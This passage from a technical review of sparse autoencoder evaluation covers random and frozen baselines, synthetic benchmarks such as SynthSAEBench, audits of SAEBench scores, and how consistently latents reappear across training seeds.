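A strict threshold therefore reduces chance coverage much more than a narrow dictionary does. An average of best F1 scores has no threshold, so chance matches on every concept on the list raise it a little, and raise it more as the dictionary widens.

### Luck and accidental correlation

Researchers can remove this kind of luck with held-out selection, choosing the latent (and its threshold, if it has one) on one part of the data and scoring it on another. A latent that shared five pictures with the concept by accident will share an average of 0.4 pictures out of the next 20, so its F1 drops from 0.25 to about 0.02. Board reconstruction for chess uses held-out selection, but MATCHScore does not.

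Testing on new data doesn't rule out a random latent that really does correlate with the concept. Benson, Yang and Reichstein calculate in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that in a 64-dimensional space, the closest of 1,024 random vectors has a cosine of about 0.41 with any given direction. Suppose a concept's examples lie four standard deviations from everything else along the concept's own direction, and the activations vary equally in all directions. Reading along the concept's direction then gives an AUROC of 0.998, and reading along the closest random vector gives about 0.88, on new data as well as old. The effect is smaller in larger spaces. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the closest of 73,728 random vectors has a cosine of only about 0.09, which gives an AUROC of about 0.60 under the same assumptions.

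Researchers deal with both problems by running the whole procedure on an untrained dictionary and subtracting its score, as in the adjusted MATCHScore. The untrained dictionary needs the same width and sparsity as the trained one. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used random directions with no sparsity beyond a ReLU, so about half of them were active on each token. Without matched sparsity, a test that mostly measures whether a unit fires will favour units that fire on nearly everything. When the study scored each unit on passages written for a different feature's name, accuracy was still between 36% and 66% for random directions and the model's own neurons, compared with 2% to 4% for SAE latents.

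Subtracting the baseline also has a drawback, because concepts with higher baselines have less room to improve. A concept with a baseline of 0.4 can gain at most 0.6, while one with a baseline of 0.05 can gain up to 0.95.

### Dictionaries with one part frozen

An untrained dictionary is a weak opponent, since training could help without producing meaningful directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore built three dictionaries that learn everything except one part:

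- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random vectors that never change, and training adjusts the encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions start at random and may move, but only while their cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. After each training step, the procedure projects any direction that has gone too far back to that limit.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors are random and fixed, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

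The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. To measure interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each latent and then predicted from the description which of 100 sequences activate it. The best baseline scored 0.87 on this test, and the trained dictionary scored 0.90. On sparse probing with one latent, the baseline scored 0.69 and the trained dictionary 0.72. On causal editing, measured with RAVEL, they scored 0.73 and 0.72.

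Those figures take whichever baseline did best on each test. The results for each BatchTopK dictionary at an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs, are more mixed:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, $k=1$ | Probing, $k=5$ | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
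| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained dictionary on every metric. The frozen decoder comes close to it on probing, but its RAVEL score is barely above the 0.5 that an intervention gets for changing nothing. The soft-frozen decoder equals the trained dictionary on RAVEL but falls well behind it on probing with five latents. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

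The probing result still poses a problem for treating probing accuracy as a measure of coverage. Guessing scores 0.5. The trained dictionary gains 0.22 over guessing, and the frozen decoder gains 0.19 with no learned decoder directions. The remaining gap of 0.03 is slightly below 0.035, which Chanin estimates is the smallest reliable difference between two single runs of SAEBench's original probing test. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high baseline to the dictionary's width, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance.

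Results from other layers and models weaken the claim that the baselines match trained dictionaries. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.81 on probing and the best baseline scored 0.76. On RAVEL, the trained and frozen dictionaries for that layer and for Llama-3-8B all scored between 0.48 and 0.54, but these scores are close because none of the dictionaries does much better than changing nothing. Even with only three runs each, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of the 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of the 30 on RAVEL.

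### What the frozen dictionaries still learn

One reply to these results is that the baselines are less random than their names suggest. The frozen-decoder dictionary has about 170 million trained encoder weights, and the encoder alone determines when a latent fires. Sparse probing uses only when and how strongly latents fire, so this baseline's good score is hardly surprising. In the version that scored 0.69, even the decoder directions carry some information, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

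They suggest that the trained encoder learns to pick useful combinations from many random directions, though they don't claim to have confirmed this. If they are right, a high probing score still reflects learning, but it doesn't show that training found the model's own directions. This matters more for direction match and steering, which depend on the decoder, than for testing whether some latent detects London.

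The soft-frozen decoder is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues take its good RAVEL score as evidence that a dictionary can do well without meaningful directions. They calculate that a given feature direction has a negligible chance (below $10^{-315}$) of lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting vectors. But a direction that stays near its starting vector can still turn partly towards a feature. Even if its cosine with the starting vector must stay above a tighter limit of 0.95, it can reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to that vector, over three times the cosine of the closest random vector.

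The results with tighter limits fit that explanation on only one test. With the limit at 0.95, the RAVEL score was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for fully frozen directions drawn in the same way, so small learned movements closed about three quarters of the gap to the trained dictionary. But on single-latent probing, the dictionary with those movements scored slightly lower than the fully frozen one (0.64 against 0.67).

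Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing their results on each test. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) has since used the frozen decoder as one of its controls, and so have Benson and colleagues.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

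Researchers can also train a dictionary as usual, but on a model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to judge whether the latent fires on the tokens marked in a text.

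In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a further control, which replaced each token's input vector with new noise every time the token occurred. In the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones.

The control with fresh noise suggests that this happens because even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time. A dictionary can recover that regularity and produce a latent for a single word, and such a latent is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, the latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

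A latent that fires on the word "London" would count as covering London even if the network had random weights. Coverage of a concept can therefore be credited to the model only if the concept takes some computation to work out from the text. Piece positions in chess do, and dictionaries trained on a random network scored close to zero on board reconstruction. Heap and colleagues suggest a different reason for the contrast between language and chess. Concepts in language are rare in a way that lines up with their meaning, they argue, while useful concepts in board games may not be.

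A comment on the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays the view of Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others that the result is valid but partly due to how explanations are written and scored. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high explanation scores for a random GPT-2, but the random model shows none of the consistency between retrained dictionaries that the paper measures in the trained model.

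### Land-cover classes in satellite embeddings

Benson and colleagues ran the same coverage test on raw activations, trained dictionaries and two kinds of random dictionary. They used AlphaEarth, a Google model that uses 64 numbers to summarise a year of satellite images of each 10-metre square of land. Their dictionaries had 1,024 latents, of which about 16 were active per square. The concepts were 159 classes from published maps, such as types of forest, soil and road.

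Unique coverage (UCov) counts the classes that at least one latent can pick out. Let $A_{jc}$ be the AUROC of latent $j$ for class $c$, measured on equal numbers of squares inside and outside the class. Then

$$\text{UCov}_\tau = \left|\left\{c : \max_j\, \max(A_{jc},\, 1-A_{jc}) \ge \tau\right\}\right|$$

The inner maximum gives credit to a latent that marks a class by staying silent on it. These are the scores at two thresholds, from one run each:

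| Representation | Units | Classes at 0.60 | Classes at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embedding | 64 | 151 | 147 |
| Principal components (PCA) | 64 | 153 | 143 |
| Trained Matryoshka | 1,024 | 146 | 126 |
| Trained BatchTopK | 1,024 | 140 | 116 |
| Trained ReLU | 1,024 | 111 | 87 |
| Frozen decoder | 1,024 | 129 | 110 |
| Untrained dictionary | 1,024 | 120 | 88 |

PCA covers more classes at the 0.60 threshold than any dictionary, even though it only rotates the 64 axes so that the first few capture as much variance as possible. The ReLU dictionary covers fewer classes than the untrained one at both thresholds. BatchTopK covers 140 classes, or 88% of the list, which would sound impressive if reported without the 75% that random directions cover.

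Sampling luck can't explain the untrained dictionary's 120 matches. With 2,500 squares that have the concept and 2,500 that don't, the AUROC of an unrelated latent has a standard deviation of about 0.008, so 0.60 is about twelve standard deviations from chance. The matches are real correlations of a kind common in 64 dimensions, and choosing latents on separate data wouldn't remove them.

The two random dictionaries also help separate the effect of training the encoder from that of training the decoder. Training the encoder adds 9 classes at the lower threshold and 22 at the higher one. For BatchTopK, training the decoder as well adds another 11 at the lower threshold and 6 at the higher one. Without repeated runs, it's unclear whether differences this small would recur.

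The raw embedding does so well partly because its units are always active. A latent that never fires outside a class has an AUROC of $0.5 + r/2$, where $r$ is the share of the class on which it fires. To reach 0.65, it has to fire on 30% of the class, but the average latent fires on only 1.6% of all squares. UCov also lets one unit count for any number of classes. Benson and colleagues sorted the classes into 20 broad groups and found that the median raw dimension matched 12 of the groups. The raw embedding therefore covers nearly the whole list without a separate unit for most classes.

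This comparison is fair only if every representation is scored with the same statistic. Benson and colleagues give the example of a rule that credits each unit only with its single best class. The raw embedding has 64 units, so it could cover at most 64 of the 159 classes, while a dictionary with 1,024 latents could cover all of them. The rule alone would make the dictionary appear to have much better coverage.

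Measuring how specific the latents are doesn't reliably separate learned coverage from chance coverage either. In the trained BatchTopK dictionary, 94% of the live latents matched at most one of the 20 groups, compared with 89% with the frozen decoder. Most of these latents match no group because they rarely fire. Another score, which adds up credit over all matching latents, rose from 16 to 133 when an untrained dictionary widened from 64 to 1,024 latents. This score was also higher for the frozen decoder than for the trained BatchTopK dictionary.

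### Why some tests detect training and others do not

In both studies, trained dictionaries reconstruct the data better than random ones. On AlphaEarth, the trained BatchTopK dictionary left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, while the frozen decoder left 22%. This is expected because training minimises this error directly. A low error doesn't show that any latent matches a concept.

Klotz and colleagues compared trained dictionaries for image models with an untrained one and with random activations on tests of meaning. MATCHScore dropped clearly in both cases, for single latents and for groups. TAPAScore, their test on edited pictures, dropped to nearly zero. A score for the similarity of the pictures that activate a latent barely changed. A score for how well the latents preserve which pictures are close neighbours was higher for the untrained dictionary than for the trained ones.

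The scores that failed measure properties that a random projection largely preserves. The image model has already placed similar pictures close together, and random projections roughly preserve distances, so the pictures at the far end of any direction will tend to look alike. MATCHScore measures agreement with particular labels, which few random latents can achieve. A high TAPAScore is even harder to get by chance, because the matched latents also have to respond correctly when one attribute of a picture changes.

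Sparse probing also uses labels but separates trained from untrained dictionaries much less clearly. This is probably partly because its classes are balanced, which hides false alarms and so gives substantial credit for weak correlations. A wide random dictionary has many features that correlate weakly with a concept.

The controls also differ. Klotz and colleagues used a fully untrained dictionary with at most 4,096 latents, whereas the frozen-decoder dictionary had a trained encoder and 73,728 latents. These differences, rather than the tests, could explain part of the contrast between the two studies.

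Some tests even give higher scores to dictionaries with less training. Chanin tracked two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka dictionaries over 1.5 billion tokens of training on Gemma-2-2B. When the test removed 500 latents at a time, two SAEBench scores fell as training went on, so at face value a dictionary that had barely begun training would look better. One score measures whether removing latents can rid a classifier of a misleading association, such as one between profession and gender. The other measures whether removing the latents for one class leaves classifiers for other classes intact.

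## Artificial data in which every feature is known

Two SAEBench scores fell as Chanin trained dictionaries for longer. This is more likely due to a flaw in the scores than in the training, but researchers can't check this directly on a language model because its true features are unknown. They can check it on artificial data by choosing the feature directions, generating activations from them, training a dictionary on the activations alone, and comparing its latents with the chosen directions.

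### How researchers make the data

Researchers build each activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, the form that most work on dictionaries assumes for real activations:

1. Draw $N$ random directions $w_i$ of length 1, with $N$ larger than the number of dimensions.
2. For each sample, decide at random which features are present.
3. Draw a strength $f_i$ for each of those, and set the others to zero.
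4. Add up the directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant $b$ if there is one.

The list of features is complete because nothing else went into the data. Every feature is also a direction in the activations, whereas a model may not represent every London borough or bird attribute as one. If the dictionary has no latent for a feature, the cause must be the dictionary's width or its training.

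### Scores for directions and scores for firing

The simplest score looks for the latent whose decoder direction $d_j$ is nearest to each feature:

$$\text{recovery}(i) = \max_j \cos(w_i, d_j)$$

A feature counts as recovered if this exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. Two features can share a latent under this rule. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) prevents that by pairing features and latents one to one. An algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, and for a dictionary with $m$ latents

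$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |\cos(w_i, d_j)|$$

Neither score depends on when a latent fires, so researchers measure this separately. They treat each latent as a detector of the feature closest to it in direction, compute its F1 score at a threshold of zero, and average the scores over all latents.

Suppose that features A, B and C have perpendicular directions, and that each is present in 100 of 1,000 samples, never two at once. Here are three possible dictionaries with three latents each:

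| Dictionary | Average nearest cosine | MCC | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact directions, but each latent also fires on 300 wrong samples | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Exact firing, but each direction leans towards another feature | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Two copies of A, and one latent halfway between B and C that fires on both | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

The first dictionary scores perfectly on direction but poorly on firing, and the second does the reverse. The third has no separate latents for B and C but still gets an F1 of 0.89, because F1 is averaged over latents and the spare copy of A counts as a second success. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore also reports uniqueness, which is the number of distinct features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. The third dictionary has a uniqueness of 2/3.

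MCC can also be high when a dictionary misses many features. If there are 16,384 features and 4,096 latents, MCC averages over 4,096 pairs, so a dictionary with a perfect MCC of 1.0 would still lack a latent for three quarters of the features.

### Good reconstruction without the planted features

Korznikov and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space. They matched their dictionaries to the data by using 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, the true average number of features per sample. Every feature was equally common in one version of the data, while in the other, frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million samples to 6 in 100.

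| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

When feature frequencies were uneven, all four dictionary designs explained about 71% of the variance, even though they recovered almost only the most common features. Under this distribution, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, so a dictionary can explain much of the variance while missing nearly every feature on the list.

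The equal-frequency version is more damaging because no small group of features dominates it. The three failing designs still explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine above 0.8. Nearly all of that reconstruction came from directions that weren't planted in the data. TopK succeeded on the same data, so the features were possible to find.

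Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents per sample, which allows fewer alternative solutions. But they found no such advantage on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, where TopK dictionaries with frozen parts were competitive with the fully trained one. They conclude that the advantage comes from the simplified data.

TopK doesn't always win on artificial data either. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, varied the number of features and the unevenness of their frequencies across 16 settings, in 768 dimensions with about 60 features per sample. These are the average cosines after one-to-one matching when all features were equally common:

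| Features planted | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The 0.18 is barely above the roughly 0.14 that random directions would give. So TopK failed here with 12 features per dimension, although it succeeded with 32 per dimension in the other experiment. Recovery also fell as frequencies became more uneven. Choi and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity may explain why some synthetic studies report success and others failure.

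Choi and colleagues also found a real case of good directions with poorer activations. In the ReLU dictionary for 3,072 features, the correlation between true and estimated strengths was 0.83. It rose to 0.98 when they kept the learned directions and replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for each sample. With 12,288 features, the same step raised the correlation only from 0.16 to 0.17, because the directions themselves were wrong. A method that uses this optimisation throughout training, along with some other changes, recovered directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 settings, so the features were recoverable and the usual way of training an SAE had failed to recover them.

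Features that imply one another cause further trouble. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on data with nested features, expecting each dictionary either to recover the features or to merge them. None did either. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical feature's nearest latent had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times too many latents fired. The proof about "starts with S" and "snake" concerns what the training objective rewards, and these dictionaries apparently never got as far as the solution it rewards. (The runs covered 10 of 165 planned combinations of settings, and the criterion for recovery was a strict cosine of 0.95.)

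### SynthSAEBench

Independent features imitate language poorly because features in language can depend on each other. For example, a text about golden retrievers is always about dogs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger artificial model with several kinds of structure. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and a typical sample contains about 34 of the features.

- **Uneven frequency:** the base probability of a feature falls from 0.4 for the most common to 0.0005 for the rarest.
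- **Hierarchy:** 10,880 of the features form 128 trees, in which each feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be present only if its parent is, and siblings never occur together.
- **Correlation:** to decide which features are present, the generator draws one normally distributed number per feature and checks whether it exceeds that feature's threshold. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to appear together.
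- **Superposition:** the average feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about this crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, on the reasoning that dictionaries for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five dictionary designs at various L0 values, with five seeds each. One design, Matching Pursuit, chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next.

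Matryoshka dictionaries had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit explained even more of the variance while its MCC and F1 fell. It apparently used the accidental overlap between features to reconstruct activations without learning the features.

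No dictionary had an average F1 above about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes on the 4,096 most common features. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because each probe had its own tuned threshold, whereas the threshold for every latent was fixed at zero. Higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, as it did for the first-letter latents in Gemma-2-2B.

When the strengths of the features varied more, the direction score (MCC) rose for every design because strong firings made directions easier to learn, but the firing score (F1) fell because weak firings were hard to tell from interference.

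An MCC of 1.0 may be out of reach for a dictionary this narrow. Suppose a parent feature has a latent but its four children don't, and each child is present in a quarter of the parent's occurrences, at the same strength as the parent. The decoder direction with the lowest error is then the parent's direction plus a quarter of each child's. If the five directions are perpendicular, its cosine with the parent is

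$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4 \times 0.25^2}} \approx 0.89$$

even if the latent fires at exactly the right times. Chanin (2026) measured the overall effect while working on a post, *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*. A decoder with 4,096 latents, trained on the true feature activations, reached an MCC of about 0.87. The best dictionary in the original comparison had 0.78, so it was closer to its practical limit than it seems.

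### Auditing the scores used on real models

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin used SynthSAEBench to check the tests in SAEBench. The audit covers both versions of sparse probing, RAVEL, automatically generated explanations, and the two tests whose scores fell during training, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). SCR removes the $n$ latents most associated with a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions. TPP removes the $n$ latents that matter most to a classifier for one class and compares the damage to that classifier with the damage to the classifiers for other classes.

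The smallest reliable differences quoted in earlier sections come from Chanin's five repeat runs of each test on one dictionary. If a test's scores have standard deviation $s$ over those runs, two dictionaries scored once each must differ by about $3.93s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The factor is larger than the usual 2.77 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

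| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Explanations | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 removed | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| TPP, 50 removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

TPP with 10 latents removed is useless for a single comparison, because the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score. Results were similar for three other dictionaries, including ones for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B.

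Most other scores rose during training, but TPP fell for all four dictionaries whenever the test removed 50 or more latents, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries even at its standard setting of 10. The declines at high settings may occur because a better dictionary keeps a concept in fewer latents, so removing 500 also removes hundreds of unrelated ones. If so, the score would be misleading, because it would fall as the dictionary improved.

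**Agreement with true quality.** Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on SynthSAEBench, five designs at seven L0 values each, and built artificial versions of three tests. Each dictionary has 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed it learns roughly the 4,096 most common features and treated the other 12,288 as outside its capacity. Some probing tasks test for a single feature. Others combine two or three features with AND or OR, to imitate human concepts that a model may split into several features, such as "starts with L".

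A good test should rank the dictionaries in roughly the same order as MCC does when the task concerns features within capacity. For features outside it, there should be no such agreement. The table gives rank correlations with MCC, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the reverse order:

| Test and features | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one feature within capacity | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
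| Probing, combination within capacity | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Probing, one feature outside capacity | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, within capacity | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, outside capacity | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, within capacity | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

(The settings are 1, 4 and 16 latents for probing, and 10, 100 and 500 removed latents for TPP and SCR.)

Probing tracks dictionary quality reasonably well. TPP tracks it better on features that the dictionaries weren't expected to contain than on features they were expected to contain. When 500 latents are removed, better dictionaries tend to score lower on SCR. Even at SCR's standard setting, an ideal dictionary built from the true directions and activations scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. These results support Chanin's recommendation against using either TPP or SCR.

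Probing distinguishes poorly between dictionaries when accuracy is near its maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every trained dictionary identified single features within capacity with more than 99% accuracy, but the dictionaries' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A coverage test based on that accuracy would report every such feature as covered in nearly every dictionary, regardless of how far the latents were from the planted directions.

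Probing also agrees less well with firing F1. For single features within capacity, the rank correlation between the two was 0.31 when the probe used one latent and −0.22 when it used 16. With a fitted threshold and balanced classes, weak false alarms lower a latent's probing score only slightly, as with latent B in the earlier example of a rare concept.

Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of a real dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing and the explanation score were essentially unchanged, because both use only the encoder. RAVEL, which does depend on the decoder directions, dropped from 0.70 to 0.29.

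Developers usually compare dictionaries that differ in one small setting. Chanin trained four such Matryoshka variants on Gemma-2-2B, each from three seeds, and computed 34 scores. On nine of those scores, including single-latent probing on the original 35 tasks and the standard versions of SCR and TPP, the best variant was different for each seed.

That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if winners were random, three seeds would pick three different variants out of four 38% of the time, and nine out of 34 is only 26%. The breakdown of variance is more convincing. For single-latent probing on the original tasks, the choice of variant accounted for 5% of the variance in scores and the seed for 71%. The variant's share was clearly above chance on only seven of the 34 scores. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the others were the newer probing test at $k=1$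 and $k=5$ and the combined RAVEL score. The tests mostly agreed on the ranking of four dictionaries that differed much more, so they can distinguish very different dictionaries but mostly not similar ones.

### What carries over to real models

A single counterexample in artificial data can disprove a general claim. Good reconstruction didn't guarantee the right features even in 100 dimensions with independent features and the correct number of latents, so on real models too we need other evidence besides reconstruction. Similarly, SCR penalizes a dictionary made of the true features, and that fault doesn't depend on language.

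Failure on SynthSAEBench is a bad sign for an SAE design, but it doesn't prove that the design will fail on real activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the stronger claim that a design that fails on the artificial data has little hope on a language model, because SAEs assume that features are directions and the artificial data satisfies that assumption by construction. This follows only if the artificial data is no harder than real activations in other respects. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how crowded they are or how strongly they correlate, and a model may arrange related features in ways that make them easier to separate than random directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had no way to know the right settings for the artificial data.

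The percentages and the rankings of designs transfer least to language models. Shi and colleagues point out that such comparisons establish recovery only for the chosen generator. Results also vary a great deal between studies that use the same generator. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka had the lowest average nearest cosine, although it had the highest MCC in the original comparison. The two studies used different scores and training settings, but a ranking that reverses this easily is a poor guide to choosing a dictionary for a language model.

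The audit's correlations also depend on the data. When Chanin changed how often features occur or how much their strengths vary, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Probing for features outside capacity also began to correlate with MCC, at about 0.7 in two of the three variants. Each variant used only five trained dictionaries.

Improvements on artificial data do not always carry over to language models. In the post about Claude, Chanin describes letting the model run its own experiments to raise scores on SynthSAEBench. Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the linear probes, and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. The results on language models were mixed, and a new encoder that had helped on the benchmark seemed to break at the same setting. Chanin suspects that some of the gain came from tuning to one particular artificial model.

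Patterns that appear in both artificial data and language models are better supported. Matryoshka's mix of better latents and worse reconstruction, the effect of L0 on precision and recall, and the advantage of linear probes all appeared in language models first. The agreement is partly by design, though, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included hierarchy and correlation because both were known to cause trouble for SAEs. Artificial data can't reveal a difficulty that nobody thought to build in. Artificial activations also can't test a matching rule that needs text, so RAVEL and explanation match have had no comparable check.

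Researchers can't compute MCC with the true features on a language model, but they can measure how closely two dictionaries trained from different seeds agree in their directions. Across the settings that Choi and colleagues tried, this agreement had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the dictionaries recovered the planted directions.

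## How coverage changes when the dictionary is retrained from another seed

A dictionary starts training from random weights, and two runs that differ only in those weights can end up with different latents. If one run has a latent for London and the other doesn't, a coverage figure from a single run depends partly on the seed. Most research on this compares the latents of two runs without using a concept list, so its results don't measure coverage directly.

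### Pairing latents from two runs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one run has nothing to do with latent 500 in another. Researchers usually pair latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. As with planted features, they use either the nearest neighbour or the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. These rules can disagree, as in this made-up example with two latents from each run:

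| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Both A1 and A2 have B1 as their nearest neighbour. The one-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because this gives a higher total similarity (0.60 + 0.90) than the alternative (0.95 + 0.20). A1 then appears to have no good match, although B1 is almost identical to it. The nearest neighbour is more relevant to coverage, since two latents in one run may cover what a single latent covers in the other.

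The choice between the two rules seldom matters in practice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that the share of matching latents was essentially the same under either rule. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues report that the sets of latents matched by the two rules were about 98% the same.

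The match threshold matters much more. A common choice is a cosine of 0.7, which is far above the roughly 0.14 that random directions reach in a 768-dimensional space. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 46° apart, and only about half of each one's squared length lies along the other. Also, if A matches B at 0.7 and B matches C at 0.7, A and C can be perpendicular.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) matched only about 20% of latents between seeds at a threshold of 0.9, in dictionaries with 16,384 latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold step by step, every design they tested had fewer reappearing latents, but the ranking of the designs stayed the same. So it is fairly safe to compare designs at one threshold, but a figure such as "30% shared" is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

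### How many latents two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries from different seeds on the output of a feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if comparing encoders and comparing decoders both matched it to the same latent in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared. For dictionaries with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, about 30% were shared.

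Many of the features without a close match in the other run, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, seem to stand for real concepts. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation predicted well when it fired (a score of 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72). Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on characters inside longer words. If a concept list included those abbreviations, its measured coverage could easily differ between the two runs.

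Several choices affected the share:

- **Width:** wider dictionaries had less in common.
- **Active latents:** raising $k$ in a TopK dictionary also lowered the overlap.
- **Training time:** longer training raised it.
- **Layer:** overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.
- **Design:** on GPT-2, ReLU and Gated dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones.

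Absorption becomes less common as more latents are active, but raising $k$ didn't bring the runs closer together. This suggests that absorption isn't the main cause of their disagreement.

Overlap between seeds also depends on the training objective. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work that found more than 90% overlap between ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2. However, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) also trained dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. The latents in these dictionaries were not robust across seeds, presumably because many different sets of directions lead to nearly the same predictions.

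Data order also affects which latents a dictionary learns. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, two runs with the same starting weights but a different data order diverged during training until only 30% of their latents matched at a threshold of 0.9. Between runs with different seeds, the overlap grew from nearly zero as training went on, so a low match rate between seeds may partly reflect a short training run.

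Public dictionaries may not be independent runs. Google's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between dictionaries with different starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose then extended the Pythia comparison to nine runs. About 35% of a run's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. So the chance must vary widely, with some latents reappearing in nearly every run and others in almost none.

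### The case that runs can agree more

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this picture is too pessimistic. They measure agreement by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between two trained dictionaries, instead of between one dictionary and the true features. The MCC was about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M.

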